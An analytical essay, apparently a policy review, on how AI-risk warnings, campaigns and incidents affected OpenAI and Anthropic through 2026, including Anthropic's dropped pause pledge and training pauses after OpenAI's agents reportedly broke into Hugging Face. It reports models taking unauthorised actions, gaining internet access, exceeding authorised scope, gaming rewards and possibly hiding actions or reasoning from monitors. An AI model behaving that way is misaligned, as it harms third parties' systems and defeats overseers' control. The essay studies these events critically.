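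Some of the conditions only preserved what OpenAI already had. The agreement with the California Attorney General traces the safety committee's authority to a board decision of September 2024. The two boards can also overlap almost completely, because only two of the non-profit's directors must stay off the corporation's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the non-profit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

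OpenAI gave up some freedom and some time, but it was able to form its public benefit corporation and did not have to withdraw or delay any models. The attorneys general secured a committee that could, at its members' discretion, order an expensive delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, after 29 months, and had never announced a pause under it.

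The promise had always had an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic changed other requirements too. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these revisions:

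- October 2024: it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and act on its own would now trigger further tests instead of stricter safeguards.
- March 2025: it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- May 2025: it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, in the same month that it first applied level 3.

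Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and some of the changes may have improved the policy. For instance, it found that testing every three months left teams too little time to develop better tests. But all three changes made the policy easier to comply with, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite concern its evidence, its rivals and the government. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use the results to persuade others to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also produced ambiguous evidence, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act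 and that a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that no one could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that a company's staff have an incentive not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force the company to pause. This problem affects any framework in which developers assess their own models, so it is as much an argument for outside inspectors as for dropping the promise.

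Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race with a careless rival, when people who fear a catastrophe would most want someone to slow down.

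Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim accepts that this is logical on its own terms but objects to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to some safeguards alone, and thinks the honest phrase is "will not". He thinks the company has admitted that voluntary commitments do not work, and he hopes this will strengthen the case for binding ones.

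Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change by telling Transformer that if the company stopped while others went ahead, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". Williams and Freund, by contrast, believe a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. No leading developer had tried a pause by then, so there was no direct evidence for either view. Kaplan is probably right that a company without frontier models would know less about them, but people would not necessarily believe it less, since they might also doubt the warnings of a company that profits from going ahead.

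Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to approve of it on balance, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also welcome a new requirement to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worry that other developers will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

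Some people were suspicious of the timing because Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. An unnamed source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the two were unrelated. Anthropic's published list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May 2026.

Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards in the rewrite and removed mostly promises about models it had not yet built. This is a reason for campaigners to give more weight to safeguards a developer already runs than to ones it promises for later, when the burden may be much greater.

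### Why it is hard to stop alone

A company that stops training loses customers to its rivals, and then probably staff and investors. Anthropic argues that a pause by a careful developer might also hurt the public, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this is correct depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose three developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. If one developer stops, it falls to 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so a single developer can remove about a third of the risk.

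Now suppose that all the danger comes from whichever of the three developers builds superintelligence first, and that each is equally likely to do so. The careful one would cause a catastrophe 2% of the time and each of the others 5%, so the total risk is (2 + 5 + 5)/3, or 4%. If the careful developer stops, one of the others builds it first and the risk rises to 5%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument works only if the danger resembles a race and Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Some dangers do not resemble a race. OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by ceasing to develop them, whatever its competitors were doing.

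The signers of the pause letter addressed every lab at once so that no lab would have to pause alone. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an "out-of-control race", and a lab loses less by leaving a race if its competitors leave too. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that an enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause only in the West would have more ambiguous effects. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how developers could stop together when one of them discovers that a model has dangerous capabilities.

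A joint pause needs someone to verify that all the participants have stopped. Companies that agree to hold back products may also be breaking competition law. And a developer slightly behind the leaders may not want one, because it would rather catch up while a rival pauses.

### Specific demands and legal power

If campaigns work better when they make a specific demand and someone can enforce it, the cases with both should show more success. The table leaves out laws passed later and counts an enforcer only if that person or body was using its power at the time.

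| Campaign | Specific demand | Enforcer | Developers' response | Cost to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | None | No pause | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | None | Signatures, then voluntary commitments | Low |
| Advice on safety frameworks, 2023 | Yes | None | Frameworks and some new safeguards | Low to moderate |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Yes | None | No visible change | None |
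| Complaint about DeepMind, August 2025 | Yes | None | Prompter reporting in November | Low |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | None | No halt | None |
| Letter on OpenAI's structure, April 2025 | Yes | Two attorneys general | Non-profit kept control | Moderate |

The pause letter and the hunger strikes both included specific demands, but neither visibly changed what developers did, so a specific demand was clearly not enough. The demands did make the failure easy to see. Nobody can judge whether developers complied with the extinction statement, because it contained no specific demand.

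The OpenAI campaign had an enforcer and the firmest result, which fits the idea that an enforcer helps, but it is only one case and differed from the rest in other ways. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to a new plan, while the pause letter's signers wanted companies to stop what they were already doing. Keeping a non-profit in charge is also a much smaller concession than pausing training for six months. And the campaigners wrote to officials who were already investigating, so they may have chosen a case that was already going their way.

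An episode from 2023 suggests that legal power can also produce an expensive response. Nine days after the date on the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. By contrast, no developer announced a pause in response to the letter, which more than 30,000 people signed. However, the authority was concerned with privacy, not extinction, and Italy is a small part of OpenAI's market.

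## Warnings from employees and founders, and the training pauses of 2026

A developer can ignore a petition from strangers more easily than one from the people who train its models. Few people have trained a leading AI model, and a researcher who quits often takes that experience to a rival. Employees also know things outsiders can only guess at, such as how a model behaved in tests the company never published. If enough of them object to a project, managers have to weigh its value against the difficulty of replacing them.

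Employees have this leverage only while the company needs them and fears losing them. When a worried researcher leaves, the company can also hire someone less worried. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees signed in July 2026, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). If the companies are right, researchers may lose much of their bargaining power at about the time they would most want to use it.

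### Project Maven and the right to warn

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone programme, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the contract was small for a company of Google's size, the Pentagon found other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles.

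Staff at one company cannot stop its rivals from taking a contract, so in 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter on military AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

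Contracts can also stop employees from disclosing what they know. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. The Hill reported that they wanted developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk.

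OpenAI had already changed its terms for departing employees when the letter came out on 4 June, so the letter cannot have caused the change. In May, Vox had reported that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused to make the promise although he expected to lose his shares. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. Journalists had exposed one indefensible clause, which OpenAI could remove without changing anything about its models.

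### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* a week later. The copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day had 1,134 entries. Just under a quarter were anonymous, compared with nearly half in 2024.

Signing this letter was safer because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios. The letter was probably more a joint appeal by staff and management to Washington than a protest against management. A protest letter might have attracted fewer signatures, but it would have been better evidence of pressure on the companies.

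Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work. Most of it involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards in simulated tasks called environments. The table also includes a freeze at Anthropic in April, before the attack. Astra is a model OpenAI was then preparing to release, and "Critical" is the top risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

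| Date | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments were outpacing its checks |
| Just after the attack | OpenAI | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development | Possible Critical ability in hacking |
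| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | The attack and Astra's abilities |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Some hacking evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its own models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
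| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in tests |

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and Altman agreed with him the same day. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

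### Whether the attack or the letter stopped the training

OpenAI attributes its August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) doesn't mention the employees' letter, although the word "pacing" in the title came from the employees. The company writes that it stopped some model runs "immediately following" the attack. If it did so before 28 July, the letter's publication cannot have been the cause. But OpenAI gives no exact date, and its managers must have known about the letter before 28 July, since they helped with the wording.

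Before the accident, OpenAI's management had reportedly let the experiments continue after employees' private warnings. OpenAI's own investigation found similar signs of trouble. In one training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Management stopped only after the agents attacked another company. The attack also brought publicity and legal risk, so the accident alone may not have been enough to make them stop.

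Anthropic also paused work because of accidents, both its own and OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company writes that OpenAI's disclosure led it to investigate its own evaluations in July. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It then paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and held back its riskier training environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had meanwhile recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own tests, most of them by an Anthropic model.

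Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mentions the employees' letter in its account, but only in connection with the whole industry slowing down together. It distinguishes this from a single company putting safety before speed, as it did when it paused, and it attributes its own pauses to the incidents.

The accidents also partly explain the warnings that followed. The attack contributed to the Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Amodei gives it as one reason for writing his essay. Warnings and pauses would therefore have risen together in 2026 even if no warning had caused a pause.

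An accident gives engineers a specific fault to repair, which an open letter usually does not. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its training systems more strictly and expand monitoring. Both companies restarted once they judged the repairs good enough. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months that the signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted, and many other kinds of research continued. A company that pauses to repair a fault has no reason to stay paused after the repair, even if someone has warned it that more capable models will be dangerous in ways nobody yet knows how to fix.

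Anthropic's freeze in April doesn't fit the pattern, because no public accident came before it. In February the company had undone three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use. In April it also began a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists those transfers alongside the summer's pauses, but by Anthropic's account most of the teams had met the conditions for returning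 to their usual work by early summer, before the attack on Hugging Face.

So a developer can slow down even without an accident that makes the news, if its own staff look for problems and managers act on what they find. Public warnings may have helped indirectly by persuading Anthropic to employ such people, but they do not explain the timing. Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for years and had published a 38-page warning in January, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whereas the number of faults his company was finding changed in the spring.

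### Rules written before the accidents

The best evidence that older warnings had influence is OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow work on Astra. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI slowed it because the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that might be this good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

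Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Four days earlier, the company had restarted its largest frontier training run.

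Outside experts and some of the people warning of catastrophe had promoted this kind of rule in 2023, so it is plausible that their work delayed part of Astra's development three years later. But OpenAI might have slowed Astra anyway, because its agents had recently attacked another company. Without the attack, OpenAI might also have interpreted its own rule more leniently. The company alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and nobody had seen it apply the rule at this level before.

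The older rules did less to prevent the accidents, most of which happened during testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. Before July it mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic's models were running without their usual hacking safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities. Anthropic admits that its security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. It wrote in September that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (Anthropic).

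A written promise was not always necessary for a pause. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it still held back some of its training in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the middle of that month, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It was probably already holding back some training at the time, which is compatible with that statement because a company can stop training in some environments while the rest continues.

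### Fear of the law and of losing money

Politicians reacted quickly to the attack, but the companies had already stopped some of their work. In August, members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called the incidents a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). These statements came too late to cause OpenAI's first halt, although the company could easily have predicted a similar reaction.

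Liability was a more immediate danger. Breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and prosecution under existing law. Neither developer mentions this in its public posts as a reason for pausing, but either would be unlikely to, because the admission could help someone sue. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that liability did not matter.

In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state may obtain internal messages from July. These would be much better evidence of why OpenAI stopped than anything it has published, because managers wrote them before they knew how people would react to the decision.

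The two companies had financial reasons to pause and to continue. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and either a second attack or a delayed product would hurt them. OpenAI says its new security standards came at "great cost" and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The monitoring may cost more, because OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. This expense continues for as long as the monitoring runs, so the monitoring is better evidence of changed conduct than a two-week pause.

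Anthropic revealed its August pauses only at the end of the month, when most of the training had resumed. That delay would be strange if the company had paused mainly to look responsible, though it may have feared that an earlier announcement would alarm customers and investors. OpenAI was more open about its pauses, and it might have hoped to gain from looking careful. Some critics go further and call even the companies' warnings marketing.

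The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify because there were both safety and commercial reasons for it. Few customers would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and might break into someone else's systems, so even a developer unconcerned about catastrophe would have had a reason to hold it back. Commercial interest is less likely to stop the release of a model that does what customers ask but endangers everyone else.

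### What Amodei's essay changed

Amodei's essay had a clearer effect on outside oversight than on training. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Seventeen days later, the signers of the White House Accord, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, made a similar pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

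Judging by the dates, Amodei probably prompted Altman's promise, but something other than his warning may have persuaded Altman. The essay also contained a commitment from OpenAI's main rival, and OpenAI had to either match it or explain why it would not. The attack had also shown that outside inspection was useful. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine its internal records, and their examination revealed much about the scale of the attack.

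Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They have company hardware and office space, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

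These terms were better than the companies had first wanted. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, and Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

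OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another evaluator, has agreed to a six-week pilot (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

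This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

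The restriction matters because employees may know about problems that nobody wrote down. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This disclosure offers some protection, but readers still would not learn what the employee said.

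OpenAI connects the programme with the Accord and does not mention Altman's earlier promise. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme partly because nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one, though he also thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. California's lawsuit probably had little to do with the programme, because the suit came in the same week as OpenAI's announcement and Transluce had published its agreement on 13 November.

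### Training resumes, and three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them before restarting. By mid-November it was planning to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run to date, so the pauses had not stopped it from training on a larger scale than before.

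On 23 October OpenAI revealed the restart and announced that it had barred internet access when it overhauled its security, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. It had made that change before 1 October. On 13 October, before the change was public, nearly 500 scientists published a letter demanding that developers disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet. Anyone tracing causes from public dates could therefore wrongly conclude that the letter had led OpenAI to grant part of what the scientists wanted.

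On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

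Around the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the three said that Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and that Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni denies leaking any intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the IT department had failed to remove the access she had earlier for her work.

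OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also says it agrees with the recommendations in their letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor how models behave. The public evidence does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not published details that would let anyone check its account.

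The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking, whichever account of them is true. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid. They may have overestimated this fear, since they no longer work there. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post by Wang, who put the number of signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers. If employees write another letter that their managers have not endorsed, how many OpenAI staff sign it, and how many of them give their names, will show how much the dismissals frightened them.

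## The argument that warnings sped AI development up

Some people argue that warnings meant to slow AI development down sped it up instead. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might not have started companies to build it if nobody had warned about it.

The argument consists of three claims, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. Warnings may have drawn founders and funders into the field, they may advertise AI's power to investors and customers, and they may convince governments that the country with the best AI will dominate the rest.

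### Founders who feared AI and built it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants to shut down the AI industry, helped DeepMind get its first large investment. In 2010 he introduced its founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. Thiel became the company's first major investor, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

However, making an introduction is different from giving a warning, and Yudkowsky's fears may have had little to do with the investment. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, said in an interview summarised by Shortform (2026) that a partner at Thiel's fund championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. Mallaby also said that Thiel encouraged such unpopular bets.

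The evidence about OpenAI is better, because its founders wrote down their reasons at the time. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Altman thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than out of hatred, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

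On 25 May Altman emailed Elon Musk, who had also warned about AI in public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, which a lawsuit later made public. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. OpenAI launched that December.

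Altman had accepted that AI was dangerous but rejected the remedy. Musk also worried about who would win the race to develop it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he believed it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Associated Press' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes how the founders later argued among themselves about avoiding an AI "dictatorship".

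The founders feared both that nobody would be able to control AI and that the wrong person would control it. The second fear explains much better why they started a company, because it gave them a reason to hurry, while the first was a reason to slow down. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mainly warned about loss of control, so Altman and Musk accepted their premise that AI would be enormously powerful but drew a different conclusion from it.

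The emails are better evidence than interviews given years later, since neither man was writing for the public. But Altman wanted Musk's money and support, so he had a reason to write what Musk would like to hear, and the parties to a lawsuit choose documents that help their case.

Altman has since said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", a remark Alton also reports in *The end is nigh*. If that is true, Yudkowsky played a large part in speeding up the technology he wants to stop. But Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, since he also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

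The evidence about Anthropic is thinner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its non-disparagement terms, traces Anthropic's origins to mistrust of DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis. In Kokotajlo's account, reported by Windows Central, Hassabis planned to build advanced AI first and use his lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research head, did not trust him with that much power, so they founded OpenAI, and some of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after they left, so he did not witness these decisions.

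### Whether others would have built it anyway

Altman said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that OpenAI came "very close" to not starting, and that the year of discussions in 2015 was "kind of coin flippy". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it was impossible to overstate how far outside the mainstream the goal was in 2014. If the decision was that close, a persuasive book could have decided it.

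OpenAI might easily not have existed, but AI development did not depend on OpenAI alone. DeepMind already existed, and it seemed to Altman impossibly far ahead. According to Buteau, who collects Shane Legg's remarks, the DeepMind co-founder had worked out around 2001 that human-level AI might arrive by about 2028. Legg compared trends in computing power with an estimate of what the human brain does, a calculation anyone could have made without fearing the result. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses.

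Facebook invested heavily in AI even though its head, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the warnings. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a New York Times employee whose message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had written that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and that its AI laboratory had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Commercial interest was evidently enough reason for Facebook to pay for top researchers.

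An extra competitor can still make the others hurry. Google announced Gemini as its answer to GPT-4, and might have taken longer without that competition. Google's internal plans from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would help to show how much OpenAI's existence mattered. It mattered a great deal if managers brought forward the dates of several models by a year, but if the dates hardly moved, the companies were mostly following the same trends in computing and research.

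Warnings may also have led people to work at AI companies. Yudkowsky wrote a Harry Potter fan fiction novel to teach his ideas about reasoning, and the New York Times profile reports that employees of leading AI companies routinely say it inspired their choice of career. Some of them presumably work on safety and others on making models more capable. We can't tell whether the book made AI arrive sooner without knowing how many do each kind of work and what they would otherwise have done.

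### Speed and care

Even if warnings sped up the development of powerful AI, they may also have made developers more careful. A warning that inspires a founder to start an AI company with a large safety team speeds up the development of more capable systems, but it also increases the work done to make them safe.

Suppose that without warnings, very powerful AI would arrive in 20 years, and 100 people would work on its safety throughout, for a total of 2,000 person-years. Now suppose warnings bring the date forward to 12 years but raise the number of safety researchers to 300. They would do 3,600 person-years of work, more than without warnings despite the shorter time. With only 150 researchers, the total would fall to 1,800. Warnings would leave the total unchanged if they raised the number of researchers to about 167.

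This example, with its invented numbers, counts every year of work as equally useful, which is unlikely. If Amodei is right that researchers learn little about the dangers of strong models from weak ones, later work is more useful and an early arrival loses less than the example implies. But more safety researchers would not make legislatures work faster, so legislatures would still have eight fewer years.

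OpenAI's founders did intend to be careful. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He had also argued for regulation in a second blog post, reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*.

Speed sometimes took priority over care, though. In June, Altman told Musk that they should get the laboratory going before releasing a public letter he was preparing about regulation. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that they must get the best people or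 DeepMind would beat them.

Outsiders noticed early that the OpenAI founders' plan might increase the danger. OpenAI had announced that it would spread AI as widely as possible so that no one could monopolise it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this to sending every household instructions for a cheap nuclear weapon that explodes if anyone builds it slightly wrong. Someone emailed the essay to Musk in January 2016. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its research helped it recruit in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever and Musk therefore agreed in private with part of the criticism, although Altman had already written in June 2015 that the founders would need to discuss what to keep closed.

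By 2022 Altman also had competitive reasons for openness. In an email to OpenAI's board that October, quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a rival did, partly to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company indifferent to safety would have had the same plan, though he may have believed that fewer rivals would make AI safer.

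The later record is also mixed. Anthropic published the first safety framework and OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the business, but both companies built some of the most capable models in the world. A comparison with Meta, whose founder Zuckerberg had dismissed the warnings, might show whether founders who feared AI built it differently. Researchers could compare the share of staff and computing power each company devoted to safety before governments began asking for safety work. After 2023 the companies faced much the same pressure from governments and journalists, so similar conduct in that period would be little evidence about the founders' influence.

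### Warnings as advertising

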